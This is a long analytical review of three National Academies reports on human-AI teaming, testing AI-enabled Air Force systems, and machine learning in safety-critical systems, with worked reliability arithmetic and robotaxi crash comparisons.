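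The committee does not give the number of teams or their scores, so readers can't judge from the report how large either effect was. Two of its members, Nancy Cooke and Nathan McNeese, helped run the experiments. The chapter on trust also relies on a 2021 paper by two other members, Erin Chiou and John Lee. The report would have been stronger with more evidence from researchers outside the committee, although leading experts in a small field often have to assess their own work, and outside reviewers did read the draft.

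### The 57 research objectives

The report's main product is a list of 57 research objectives, organized by chapter subject. One subject is *human-systems integration*, which the National Academies committee describes as addressing human considerations while designing a system and putting it into use.

| Theme | Example of what the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Models and measures of teams | A measure of how often an AI fails to perform as promised |
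| Teamwork | Tests of AI as a coordinator that connects people and flags conflicting goals |
| Situation awareness | Ways for people to detect attacks that corrupt their information |
| Transparency and explanation | Evidence on whether to inform people before, during or after a mission |
| Interaction | Ways to regain awareness quickly when supervising a highly automated system |
| Trust | Studies of how goals and circumstances affect trust |
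| Bias | Study of errors that emerge as people and AI adapt to each other |
| Training | Simulated practice that includes rare and novel events |
| Human-systems integration | Realistic test environments for people and AI together |

Two of the proposed measures are specific enough to calculate. One, the *over-promise rate*, is the share of relevant situations in which an AI performs worse than people were led to expect. If users need a system in 200 situations and it falls short of their expectations in 30, the rate is 15 percent. Designers can reduce it by improving the system or by promising less. The rate is a good check on overselling, but a system whose designers promised nothing would score zero, so the Air Force would also need to measure usefulness.

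The other measure compares the time an AI needs to resolve an uncertainty with the time available for the decision. Suppose an officer has 60 seconds to respond to a radar contact and the AI takes 45 to identify it. The ratio is 0.75, and the officer has 15 seconds left to think and act. The committee wanted the ratio to be much less than 1. This measure has the advantage of penalising a system that is accurate but too slow to be useful.

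The National Academies committee sorted the objectives into three periods: 1 to 5 years, 6 to 10 years and 11 to 15 years. The most accessible and basic needs come first and the more advanced ones later. The committee added that "it is not possible to fully prioritize them" because all the objectives are important.

That is a weak answer to a sponsor who had asked for priorities. The periods give a rough order, and some of the work depends on other work, since researchers cannot compare two team designs without a way to measure a team. But the order is based on difficulty, so a laboratory with money for five projects cannot use it to decide which five to choose.

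The US Navy had this difficulty. It later invited 23 specialists in human factors and computer science, along with three serving sailors, to a workshop at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, where they cut the list to five priorities. The near-term priorities were measures of team effectiveness and environments for testing human-AI teams. The medium-term priority was better ways for people and AI to share tasks. The long-term priorities were AI that takes account of the state of its human teammates, and multidisciplinary development teams.

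The exercise shows that a group of experts could make the choice with a particular user in mind. The committee could fairly reply that it was writing for a broader set of military uses and that the Navy could not have made its selection without the longer list. Even so, the committee could have added a short list of first projects with little extra work.

### Whether "team" is the right word

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to describing AI as a teammate. He thinks the word raises expectations that designers can't meet and may mislead users. He prefers terms such as "supertool" or "active appliance", which make it clear that the machine serves human goals and people remain in control.

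The National Academies committee defined a team as a group whose members have different roles and depend on one another to reach a common goal. The military has long worked with animals, and a search dog fits this definition because it has its own role and adjusts to others. A helmet does not, even though a soldier relies on it. A teammate therefore need not be human, or equal to a human in ability or authority. The committee wanted people to stay in charge for legal and moral reasons, and it advised against giving AI human-like features.

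The definition is clear enough, but it doesn't really address Shneiderman's worry. Users will take "teammate" in its everyday sense, whatever the committee intends, and the committee accepts that current systems fall substantially short of being good teammates. The synthetic-teammate experiments are a better defence of the term. The AI in those experiments failed to anticipate other people's needs, and a designer who thought of it as a tool might never have looked for that fault. The best compromise may be for researchers to use "team" when deciding what to test, and for manufacturers to avoid it when describing a product to its users.

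Ryan Quandt of Claremont Graduate University (2023) argues that *Human-AI Teaming* rightly treats a team as more than the sum of its members but lacks both a theory of what a team needs beyond ordinary interaction and a model of how AI becomes part of one. A person who follows instructions at a station, unaware of any shared goal, has a role and contributes to a result but is hardly a teammate.

The committee had conceded much of this, finding that existing work described teams but did not predict how well they would perform. However, Quandt's requirement seems too strict. He wants each member to be aware of its task, aware that the others are aware of theirs, and so on without end. A search dog would fail that test, and perhaps many tired human crews would too. He is more convincing about improvisation. If an AI teammate does something unexpected, the people working with it must be able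 to tell a clever solution from a malfunction, and the report gives them little guidance on how to do so.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The committee qualified the common assumption that a person with an AI will outperform either one alone. It thought this would be true only if people can predict what the AI will do, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its advice and control it in time.

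A fair test must compare a human-AI team with the better of its two members. Suppose an officer identifies 70 percent of targets correctly, the AI identifies 90 percent, and together they identify 85 percent. A study that compared only officers with and without the AI would report a success. But the AI would have identified more targets on its own, at least under conditions covered by its training. For the team to do better than 90 percent, the officer must correct more errors than they introduce.

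*Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) reports an experiment that illustrates the difficulty. Teams managed a simulated emergency in the game NeoCITIES, and the researchers varied how many members were AI. Mixed teams scored higher and had better situation awareness than all-human teams. This supports adding AI to a team, but it doesn't show that people and AI complemented each other, because replacing a weak player with a stronger one would also raise the score.

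*Who/What Is My Teammate?* also reports that how well members thought their team shared an understanding of the task did not predict how well the team performed in the experiment. This should concern anyone who evaluates such teams by questionnaire.

### The 2022 judgment in 2026

The committee's view of AI's abilities is now more dated than its view of people. It wrote before large language models came into wide use and listed natural language among the things that AI handled poorly. Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026) describe "agentic" systems, which take open-ended actions, generate new content and have objectives that can change as they work. A blanket statement that AI cannot operate in most novel situations no longer fits such systems. It remains a sensible caution for military command, where an enemy can deliberately create conditions absent from the training data and a failure may kill people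 before anyone can correct it.

If the automation conundrum is right, the findings about people will become more important as AI improves, because operators will have fewer reasons to pay attention and less practice at taking over. Most of the supporting experiments involved simpler machines, so the size of the effect with today's systems is uncertain, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to disappear.

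Agentic systems also make the committee's conditions harder to meet. Lu and colleagues argue that it is no longer enough for a person to agree with a single output, because the plan and its priorities may change while the system is carrying it out. An officer who approves the first step may not have approved later ones. Their paper is theoretical and does not test real teams, but it identifies a gap in the 2022 report. The committee recognised that goals can shift during a mission, but took most of its evidence from machines with narrow, fixed tasks.

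As AI gets better at the work, the case for keeping an officer in charge will rest less on the officer's better judgment and more on law and accountability. US defence policy already requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A NATO working group that the committee cites concluded that real control requires, among other things, enough time to engage with a system and change its behaviour. Time may be the hardest requirement to meet, because speed is one of the military's main reasons for wanting AI.

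## The 2023 report on testing AI-enabled systems for the Air Force

The 2022 report on teaming set out research for the next fifteen years. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) is about a more immediate problem for the Air Force, which was how to decide whether an AI system is ready to use.

The Department of the Air Force paid for the study. Air Force Materiel Command and the 96th Test Wing, which tests weapons and navigation systems at Eglin Air Force Base, requested it. They wanted to know whether the Air Force Test Center could rigorously test AI under operational conditions and against realistic threats. The committee had to compare the Air Force's methods with industry's, consider how AI systems go wrong in use or under cyberattack, and recommend research to help detect and reduce such failures.

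May Casterline of NVIDIA and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University co-chaired the committee, which began work in April 2022. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) records the three-day workshop the committee held that June. Marshall Kendrick, who tests command and control software, said his squadron was just getting started with AI. Dave Coppler of another test squadron said the squadron did not want to add AI behaviour to its simulated fighters until the real ones had it.

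Air Force testers had little AI to practise on. The Air Force had funded 80 AI projects by April 2021, and 74 of them were research and development. The National Academies committee knew of no major Air Force purchasing programme that had taken modern AI beyond prototypes and demonstrations, though it could not rule out classified ones.

### How the Air Force tests an aircraft

A flight test starts with a master plan, in which the office managing the programme sets out what the system must achieve, how testers will judge it and when officials will decide whether to continue. If a new radar must detect a fighter at 100 kilometres, for example, the testers choose a set of test points, each a planned combination of speed, altitude and distance, and measure the radar's performance at each one.

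Testing traditionally has two separate phases. In *developmental testing*, engineers check that the system is safe to fly and meets the technical specifications in the contract. In *operational testing*, ordinary crews use it in conditions as close as possible to combat, to see whether they can carry out their missions with it. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both goes to operational units. Some years later, officials may declare that it has reached full operational capability, which marks the end of its development and testing.

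This works well for hardware because an aircraft changes little between upgrades and its physics is well understood. If a wing behaves well at 400 and 500 knots, engineers usually have good reason to expect the same at 450. Crews also learn the system's limits and likely failures before they rely on it. The National Academies committee attributes crews' trust in newly tested equipment to seventy years of this practice.

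### Where a learned system stops fitting

Speakers told the National Academies committee that they found it hard to write requirements for software whose performance could change with new data and with every update. A requirement that an image-recognition program be "95 percent accurate" also means little until somebody specifies the images, whereas a detection range of 100 kilometres means much the same to everyone.

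Olivia Brown of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told the 2022 workshop that developers usually test a model on data similar to its training data. Her laboratory often found that models tested this way performed much worse in use than in tests. Testers therefore have to examine the data as well as the model. They need to know whether each example is valid and whether the dataset includes everything that could affect safety. The second is very hard to establish.

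Test points also give less assurance for an AI system than for a wing. Chad Bieber of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said testers don't understand AI well enough to predict its behaviour between two tested points, much less outside the tested area.

The National Academies committee was certain that AI models would encounter conditions missing from their training data. Developers can retrain a model on the new conditions, but the new version is untested and may perform better in those conditions and worse in the old ones.

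Finally, the old process makes no provision for maintaining a model after it enters service. The committee imagined a favourable case in which the Air Force already had the data, sensible requirements and well-equipped testers. The testers would certify the model and hand it to an operational unit, as they do with an aircraft, but the unit would have nobody trained to monitor, retrain or recertify it.

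The report describes these systems inconsistently. Its summary describes AI that learns continually in the field and behaves unpredictably. Its fourth chapter says that most current models do not learn by themselves after deployment, and that the calculation inside a neural network is usually predictable even though the sensor data entering it are not. The chapter's description is more accurate, and the problem it describes is more manageable, because testers can examine a fixed version of a model that changes only when somebody installs an update.

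### What the committee learned from industry

Companies that use AI on a large scale treat training, testing and deployment as one repeating process. For example, some developers of self-driving cars record the moments when the driver and the AI disagree and use those recordings to improve the model. They test the new version in simulation and on the road before releasing it. The Air Force can't simply buy these companies' tools, because many of them need a constant, fast connection to a data centre, which a squadron near the front may not have.

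NVIDIA also described a way to limit the damage from a neural network's mistakes. If two networks each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million. But if the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, they will fail together once in 10,000. NVIDIA therefore pairs a network with software that follows written rules, and a third program chooses between them. This design can achieve the one-in-a-million rate if the two parts fail for different reasons, but the National Academies committee gives no data showing that a real system met that condition.

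The chapter on industry relies heavily on NVIDIA, which employed one of the co-chairs and supplied the chapter's diagrams. That does not make the account wrong, but NVIDIA sells hardware for this kind of work, and the committee recommended that the Air Force spend more on such infrastructure. Evidence from companies whose self-driving cars had failed would have made the comparison more useful.

### The main recommendations

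The National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, so each project invented its own. The committee thought most other government agencies were no further ahead, a point Federal News Network repeated in its coverage. The committee's broader claim that the Air Force "cannot presently successfully incorporate AI-based solutions" is too sweeping, since the report describes a weather program that reached initial operational use.

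The committee first proposed that a general or senior civilian act as a "champion" for AI testing, with a budget and authority over the separate test organisations. Nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the two services had the authority to change AI testing across the whole department. The Air Force had named a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but the job did not carry enough power.

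The National Academies committee cites as a precedent an earlier study that recommended putting one person in charge of Air Force experimentation. The Air Force gave the job to General Ellen Pawlikowski. The committee calls the result a great success but offers little evidence beyond the continued work of the group she set up. Pawlikowski also chaired the Air Force Studies Board, which oversaw the 2023 study, so an independent assessment would have been more persuasive.

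The other main findings and recommendations were:

| Area | What the committee found | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Test infrastructure | Computing and simulation were patchy and did not scale | Invest in both, and equip aircraft to record data for retraining |
| Data | The Air Force collected a great deal but stored little of it in a form developers could readily use | Make data collection and labelling part of AI development and testing |
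| Workforce | There was no record of who had AI testing skills | Survey staff, train all ranks and consider placing testers in operational units |
| Continuous testing | The line between developmental and operational testing was unclear for AI | Test from design through everyday use |
| Human-systems integration | There was no standard way to measure how well people and a system work together | Set measures during design and keep using them after fielding |
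| Deliberate attacks | Defences worked against known attacks but not new ones | Set up independent teams to attack the Air Force's own models |

Money may be as large an obstacle as authority. Kendrick pointed out that his test organisation works for fees, so it needs a contract before it can hire people or build anything. That makes it hard to prepare for AI systems that no customer has ordered yet. The committee recognised the problem at Eglin but left the Air Force to analyse the overall cost of its proposals later.

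The recommendation on human-systems integration follows from the research on teams described in the 2022 report. Experience with automated dogfighting shows why this integration belongs in testing, since pilots may switch off an AI however well it scores in a simulator. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated fights. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) later put its dogfighting AI in a real plane with a safety pilot. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, said the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers made the pilots switch it off (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*).

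The National Academies committee warned that an enemy could tamper with a model's training data, its sensor inputs or the model itself, and that testers may be unable to detect some hidden changes in advance. But much of the published research on such attacks assumed that the attacker had unrestricted access to the model, which is unlikely when the Air Force protects its systems normally. Making a model more resistant to attack also appeared to reduce its ordinary performance, and nobody understood that trade-off well. The committee wanted research on the trade-off, strong conventional cybersecurity and monitoring of models in use. The red teams it proposed would also help establish how serious the threat is in practice.

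### How much testing is enough

The study's central question was how to achieve sufficient confidence in a system that uses AI. The National Academies committee answered that this depends on context, including the urgency of the mission, the consequences of failure and how predictable the system has to be. Users have as much say as testers in whether confidence is sufficient, and they will compare the system with whatever they used before.

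The committee used the term *justified confidence* instead of the yes-or-no trust that crews place in a tested aircraft. This confidence rests on evidence and can rise or fall. A crew might first use a program for routine searches, then give it more important work as its record improves. Testers, crews and senior officials need different evidence, because an official approving a weapon has to consider the weapon's worst failures as well as its usual performance.

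The National Academies committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees such testing across the armed services, that every substantive update to a safety-critical or mission-critical system needs an operational test before crews receive it. The test can take place in a realistic simulation.

This is a sensible way to organise the decision, but it leaves open how much confidence is enough. The committee adopted a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, under which a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to approve it for a stated use. It left the Air Force to decide what counts as enough, making this one of the champion's first priorities. No single threshold could cover both a maintenance planner and a missile, but the committee could have worked one out for one or two systems as an example.

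### An image-recognition aid under both processes

In a hypothetical example, a program marks vehicles in the camera image for the crew of a surveillance aircraft. The Air Force requires at least 90 percent *recall*, the share of vehicles the program finds, and at least 80 percent *precision*, the share of its marks that are correct.

Under the old process, testers fly over a desert range and collect images containing 1,000 vehicles. The program makes 1,100 marks, 920 of them on real vehicles. Its recall is 92 percent and its precision about 84 percent, so it passes. Crews then complete the operational test over similar ground, and the Air Force fields the program.

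In winter the squadron moves to a snowy region, where the program finds only 600 of every 1,000 vehicles. Nobody measures the decline, because the squadron has no labelled images and no trained tester. Some crews stop using the program, while others keep trusting it. A corrected version must go through both phases again, so it may not arrive before the snow melts.

Brown advised developers to ask operators at the outset what conditions they expect, and to test on data altered to include those conditions. The proposed process therefore starts by consulting the crews. The testers then add snow to some of their images, find that recall falls, and release the program for desert use with a warning.

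They also follow a sequence that Jane Pinelis, then the Pentagon's chief of AI assurance, described at the workshop. They test the model alone on images the vendor has never seen, then inside the aircraft's existing systems, then with people using it. The operational test comes last and consists of many small trials in different places instead of one large one.

After the move, a tester in the squadron confirms the problem, tells the crews to switch the program off over snow, and sends recorded images back for retraining. The retrained version finds 850 of 1,000 vehicles in snow. But when the testers repeat the desert test, it finds 880 vehicles, down from 920 with the old version.

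Applied strictly, the 90 percent requirement would rule out the new version in both places. The committee's comparison with the previous way of working is more useful. If crews over snow find 700 vehicles without help and 870 with the new version, it is worth using there, while crews over desert should keep the old one. Because the marks could influence a decision to fire, the new version still needs an operational test before crews use it.

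A retest also has to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. A fall from 920 to 880 out of 1,000 vehicles is too large to dismiss as chance, but the same rates with 100 vehicles would give scores of about 92 and 88, a difference that chance could easily produce. The committee expected that later updates would usually need shorter tests, but a short test detects only large losses. Showing that a dangerous failure is very rare can take more hours of failure-free testing than is practical.

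The Project Maven team faced such a choice in 2019 or 2020. The Pentagon had set up the project in 2017 to apply AI to drone video and other intelligence. Testers found that an updated vision model performed worse than the version in use, but operators needed the update immediately, and the test itself might have been at fault. Further tests gave the same result, so the team held the update back. It then discovered that the vendor had lost several data scientists and that their less experienced replacements had supplied an insufficiently tested version.

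This is the report's best evidence for testing every update independently of the vendor, because the vendor's own tests had evidently not prevented the mistake. However, it is a single case, and the National Academies committee gives no scores.

### Whether more testing slows the Air Force down

One objection to such testing is that it takes time, and an enemy may field its own AI first. Wallin worried about the Pentagon "getting bogged down in process" and thought a program for personnel work should not face the same tests as a weapon. Delay can also leave crews with an older system that is more dangerous than an imperfect new one.

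The National Academies committee argued that continuous testing finds faults early, when they are easier to fix, and it applied the heaviest requirements only to critical systems. It also warned against delaying an AI program whenever the aircraft that will carry it falls behind schedule. It wanted the Air Force to "field to learn", giving crews a program after rigorous initial tests and improving it with their feedback. But the committee said the Air Force should lean towards caution until it had more experience.

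The committee's evidence on speed is weaker. One company working on Project Maven cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours, but the committee acknowledged that such evaluation tools measure a model's accuracy in isolation. Testing how the model behaves inside an aircraft with a crew may remain slow. The claim that the Air Force need not sacrifice speed for responsible use therefore seems too optimistic for weapons, though it is reasonable for simpler software.

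Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a member of the committee, later argued more strongly for accepting some delay. He said if the military rushes AI into use for fear of losing to China, it will discover on the battlefield that some systems don't work as intended. He was equally worried about slow updates, since a model that nobody updates could become worse than having no AI.

### Pentagon policy and later work

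When the National Academies committee reported, a 2023 Pentagon directive already required testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those using AI. The Pentagon's operational test office had not yet published general guidance on AI. An official from the office told the committee that the Defense Department was "not where we need to be", even on machine learning, and had almost no past military studies to draw on.

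The committee recommended that the Air Force consider using the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's testing guides in the meantime. Those guides came partly from a test directorate that Shanahan had set up at the office's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The committee therefore had a stake in the guides, though the report discloses his role and few other military guides existed.

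The operational test office later sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a research project led by Laura Freeman of Virginia Tech. By then the office had its own adviser on software and AI. The Air Force Test Pilot School has run its first course on testing AI and emerging technologies, in partnership with Stanford University. The committee wanted this kind of training, but it isn't clear that the report prompted the course.

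Shanahan still thought the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" when he spoke at the launch of a CNAS report on the subject, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He expected AI updates to arrive within hours or days during a war, too quickly for a central test facility to examine each one. He suggested that squadrons might have their own qualified AI testers, perhaps with a special patch like the Air Force Weapons School's.

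## The 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical systems: why current methods fall short

The Air Force committee could not say how much evidence is enough to rely on a learned system. Engineers have had methods for deciding this for airliners, railway signals and nuclear plants for decades. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why those methods work so badly for machine learning.

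George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the National Academies committee, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the study. The National Academies released the report on 22 October 2025, but its account of the field ends almost ten months earlier.

The committee focused on cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls things in the physical world. Its main examples were cars, surgical robots and the power grid. The study covered only physical harm and excluded chatbots and the wider concerns of "AI safety".

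The National Academies committee found that machine learning now matches or beats people at many tasks, but that using it in physical systems brings risks as well as opportunities. The committee describes a learned drone-racing controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily won because the controller's training did not carry over. Surgical use is more cautious. Researchers have steered a needle automatically inside a living pig, but most learned software for surgery still interprets images and video, and designers usually keep an expert in charge.

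### How engineers decide that a system is safe enough

The National Academies committee defines *harm* as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. *Risk*, as in NIST's framework, combines the frequency of harm with its severity, so engineers can compare very rare reactor meltdowns with common car crashes. *Tolerable risk* is the level that society accepts in a particular setting. A system counts as safe if its risk is below that level, even if it sometimes kills people.

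Engineers cannot determine the tolerable level of risk alone. Companies, regulators and the public have to help, and the level varies with the setting. An air force may accept more risk than an airline would from the same model of aircraft, and the Wright brothers accepted more than any passenger does now. Setting the level too high gets people hurt, while setting it too low can prevent a useful invention from developing.

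Once there is a tolerable level of risk, engineers can work backwards to how reliable each part must be. Suppose a car brakes automatically for pedestrians, and regulators will tolerate one death per 100 million hours of driving from failures to brake. A pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 10,000 hours, and half of the failures would be fatal. In 100 million hours, the car has to brake for a pedestrian 10,000 times, and two failures would cause one death on average. The braking system can therefore fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies. The designers divide this allowance among the sensors, the software and the brakes.

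Standards rate how demanding such a target is with a *safety integrity level* from 1 to 4. The committee suggests level 1 for traffic lights and level 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. A higher level usually means stricter testing, tighter limits on design and use, and more redundancy (extra parts that do the same job in case one fails).

The traditional way to organise this work is the *V-model*. Engineers start down the left side of the V, turning the requirements for the whole system into specifications for each part. They build the parts at the bottom, then work up the right side, testing the parts against their specifications and then the assembled system against its original requirements. The aim is to catch mistakes early, because a wrong requirement is far cheaper to correct on paper than in a finished car.

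These methods have an impressive record. In 2022, the fatality risk for commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew once a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

### Why learned components do not fit

The National Academies committee gives five reasons why machine learning is hard to bring into this process.

A learned model is statistical, so its outputs are always approximate. Some error comes from sensor data that any observer might find ambiguous, such as a distant shape at night. Some comes from training that rewards the wrong clue. The National Academies committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Traditional safety work concentrates on faults, but no part of that system was broken. Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work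 as designed but meet a situation beyond their abilities.

A model cannot be trusted on inputs that its training data did not cover, and coverage is hard to define for images. Two photographs of the same street differ in almost every pixel, so simply comparing pixels cannot show whether a new image is close enough to the training images. Many projects also reuse data collected for another purpose, without planning which conditions to include.

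Models are poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The committee calls deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires. If no truck in the training data carried a load that stuck out behind it, the network may have no internal feature for such a load. The network would then represent a truck carrying long poles like any other truck, and the detector for unfamiliar objects would not flag it.

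Engineers also cannot read a large network the way they read a program or a circuit diagram. They can see that it extracts useful features from an image, but they cannot inspect its millions of parameters to find a case it doesn't handle.

Finally, small deliberate changes to an input can cause large mistakes. Researchers altered the pixels in an image of a school bus too slightly for people to notice, and the network AlexNet classified it as an ostrich. In 2018, researchers put stickers on stop signs that made a vision model read them as speed limit signs. Defences had improved by the time of the report, but accuracy under attack on a standard benchmark had not risen much above 70 percent.

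Human drivers are also statistical, hard to inspect and easy to fool, but society has a century of experience with how they fail, and one driver's failures are a reasonable guide to another's. Engineers have little comparable knowledge of a new network. The third and fourth reasons therefore seem the most serious. An error rate of several percent is manageable if the system can flag doubtful cases or an engineer can find out why it fails.

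### Adapting the V-model to training data

The V-model depends on written specifications. A learned component has only its training examples, which can never include every possible image.

The National Academies committee's most promising remedy is to divide the operational domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. Designers set a target for each scenario, train the component on increasing amounts of data, and plot how its accuracy improves to estimate how much more data they need. During training they penalise errors more heavily in scenarios where a mistake could kill someone. A separate team writes its own data requirements, collects its own test data and measures the component's performance in each scenario.

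This would help the wheelchair users in the earlier pedestrian example, who could have their own scenario and target. The weakness is that the catalogue is supposed to be exhaustive, yet the committee also found that many systems operate in "open worlds", where they will encounter things nobody listed. The tests for unfamiliar objects rely on the assumption that the unusual objects engineers already know about are representative of future ones, and the committee concedes that no one can check this assumption before the system is in use.

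Overall, the report finds that current machine learning components fall short of safety standards because they give too little weight to rare events and cannot perform consistently under all operating conditions. It recommends that developers redesign them to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain. It also says that learned components will never be perfect and that the rest of the system must allow for this. Both remedies are sensible, but they require spending on different things, and the arithmetic below suggests that the second matters more for the most demanding targets.

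### Two research cultures

The committee said its most important finding was that machine learning researchers and safety engineers must reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures to realise machine learning's potential for performance and safety.

Machine learning researchers typically look for a general method that works in many environments, and they judge it by comparing its average score with those of rival methods on a shared benchmark. Safety engineers start with one system in one environment and list the ways it could hurt somebody, so they need to know about the cases that an average score leaves out.

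The National Academies committee criticizes machine learning researchers in particular for appearing ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks. It also says that companies and others have put systems into public use without ensuring they are safe. Meanwhile, many safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, and some explicitly forbid certain uses of it.

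The description is plausible, but the chapter supports it with the committee's experience rather than with a survey or a count of joint projects. Robotaxi companies are a partial exception, since they have to employ people from both fields. The committee's stronger evidence is that the two fields' methods don't match. A hazard analysis requires information about how often, and under what conditions, a part will fail, which a benchmark score cannot provide.

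### The comparison of 97 percent with one in a billion

The National Academies committee states that today's best vision algorithm classifies 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. It says a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap on their own.

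The first number, 97.0 percent, is misleading. The committee gives it for the best algorithm of 2024, but its source is a paper from 2019. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) reported 84.4 percent top-1 accuracy and 97.1 percent top-5 accuracy for their best model. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the model's first choice is right, while top-5 accuracy counts it if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Another version of the paper gives 84.3 percent for top-1, so the committee's number must be a top-5 figure.

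The top-5 measure is too lenient for a car. If the network's five guesses for a pedestrian are a post, a bin, a mailbox, a shadow and a pedestrian, the measure counts this as a success. By the stricter measure, which counts only the first guess, the model was wrong about 16 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. This widens the gap between the model's accuracy and what driving requires, but ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to driving safety. Many ImageNet categories are dog breeds, which a car doesn't need to tell apart in order to brake for a dog.

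The second number lacks a unit. Safety standards usually set the target for a continuously operating system in dangerous failures per hour, not errors per classification. A car's camera system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour, so at one error per billion classifications it would make an error about every 28,000 hours. If every error were dangerous, that rate would be 36,000 times a limit of one failure per billion hours. In practice, most single errors do no harm, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, when the car has barely moved.

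The one-in-a-billion requirement applies only to the most critical systems, such as flight controls. In IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard, the lowest integrity level allows roughly a thousand times as many dangerous failures per hour as the highest.

The National Academies committee uses different figures in the first chapter, where it calls an ImageNet error rate of 5 percent excellent and contrasts 95 percent with 99.99999999 percent. The last figure has one nine too many, making it one error in ten billion instead of one in a billion. The footnote cites the 2012 AlexNet paper, which is about image recognition and cannot support a claim about safety standards. These mistakes don't change the report's conclusions, but it is surprising that they survived review in its most quotable passage.

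A more modest version of the argument is sound. The hypothetical braking system could fail once in 5,000 emergencies, and a vision component that misses 3 percent of pedestrians fails 150 times as often. This gap is much smaller than the committee's but still far too large to ignore.

Closing the gap with more data alone would take very large amounts of it. If every tenfold increase in training data halved the error rate, going from 3 percent to one in 5,000 would take a little over seven tenfold increases, or more than ten million times as much data. Reaching one in a billion would take about 25. The actual rate of improvement varies between tasks, but diminishing returns are common. The committee is therefore right that designers of systems with demanding reliability requirements will have to get much of that reliability from somewhere other than the model.

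### Redundancy and test hours

The committee's summary suggests adding sensors such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), because they can work when camera-based recognition fails. Suppose a car has several separate channels for detecting pedestrians, each of which misses 3 percent of them. In the best case, the channels' errors are fully independent, and two channels both miss a pedestrian 9 times in 10,000. Six channels all miss with a probability of 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion, which meets the headline target.

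Real channels share some of their mistakes. Heavy snow affects cameras and lidar alike, and two networks with similar training data may both have missed the same kind of person. If a fraction s of each channel's misses are shared by all n channels, and the rest are independent, the probability that every channel misses is approximately:

0.03 × s + (0.03 × (1 − s))ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the designers add channels, but the first does not change. If 1 percent of misses are shared, the joint rate can never fall below 3 in 10,000. Reaching one in a billion would require that fewer than one miss in 30 million be shared. Even for the less demanding braking system, three channels with 1 percent shared misses would fail about once in 3,000 emergencies, more often than the required one in 5,000.

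The Air Force report describes the same problem with NVIDIA's paired networks. A fourth camera helps less than a radar that fails for different reasons. Extra channels can also cause more false alarms. If a car brakes whenever any of six channels reports a pedestrian, and each independently gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, the car will brake unnecessarily almost 6 percent of the time.

The summary's other proposal is for a component to report when it is uncertain, so that the car can slow down and look again. This may be more useful than another sensor, since caution helps even when the object remains unidentified. But the claim that low reported uncertainty can "guarantee" a sufficiently low error is too strong. The uncertainty estimate is also learned, and it is likely to be least reliable on the unfamiliar inputs where the car most needs it.

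Proving that the finished system is good enough is harder still. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, testers need that chance to be no more than 5 percent, which requires rT to be at least about 3. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than 340 years to complete the test, and a single failure would raise the required testing to about 4.7 billion hours.

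Aircraft makers combine tests with analysis of how each part works, how it can fail and whether one failure can cause another, rather than flying an airliner for billions of hours before selling it. The National Academies committee explains that engineers mostly cannot do the same for large neural networks. Nobody knows how to formally define "there is a car in this image", and mathematical proofs about networks cover only narrow properties and do not scale to large models. Engineers must therefore rely on testing, the method that works worst for very rare failures.

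### What robotaxis show about weak components

Robotaxis are the best available test of the claim that a well-designed system can make up for imperfect components. Waymo, the largest US operator, combines cameras, radar and lidar and restricts its cars to areas it has mapped and prepared for.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems, summarises how Waymo's record compares with human benchmarks. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the crash comparison in 2024. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the insurance figures, which come from Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re.

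| Measure | Waymo miles without a human driver | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to the police | 7.1 million | 55 percent lower |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | 80 percent lower |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88 percent lower |
| Insurance claims for bodily injury | 25.3 million | 92 percent lower |

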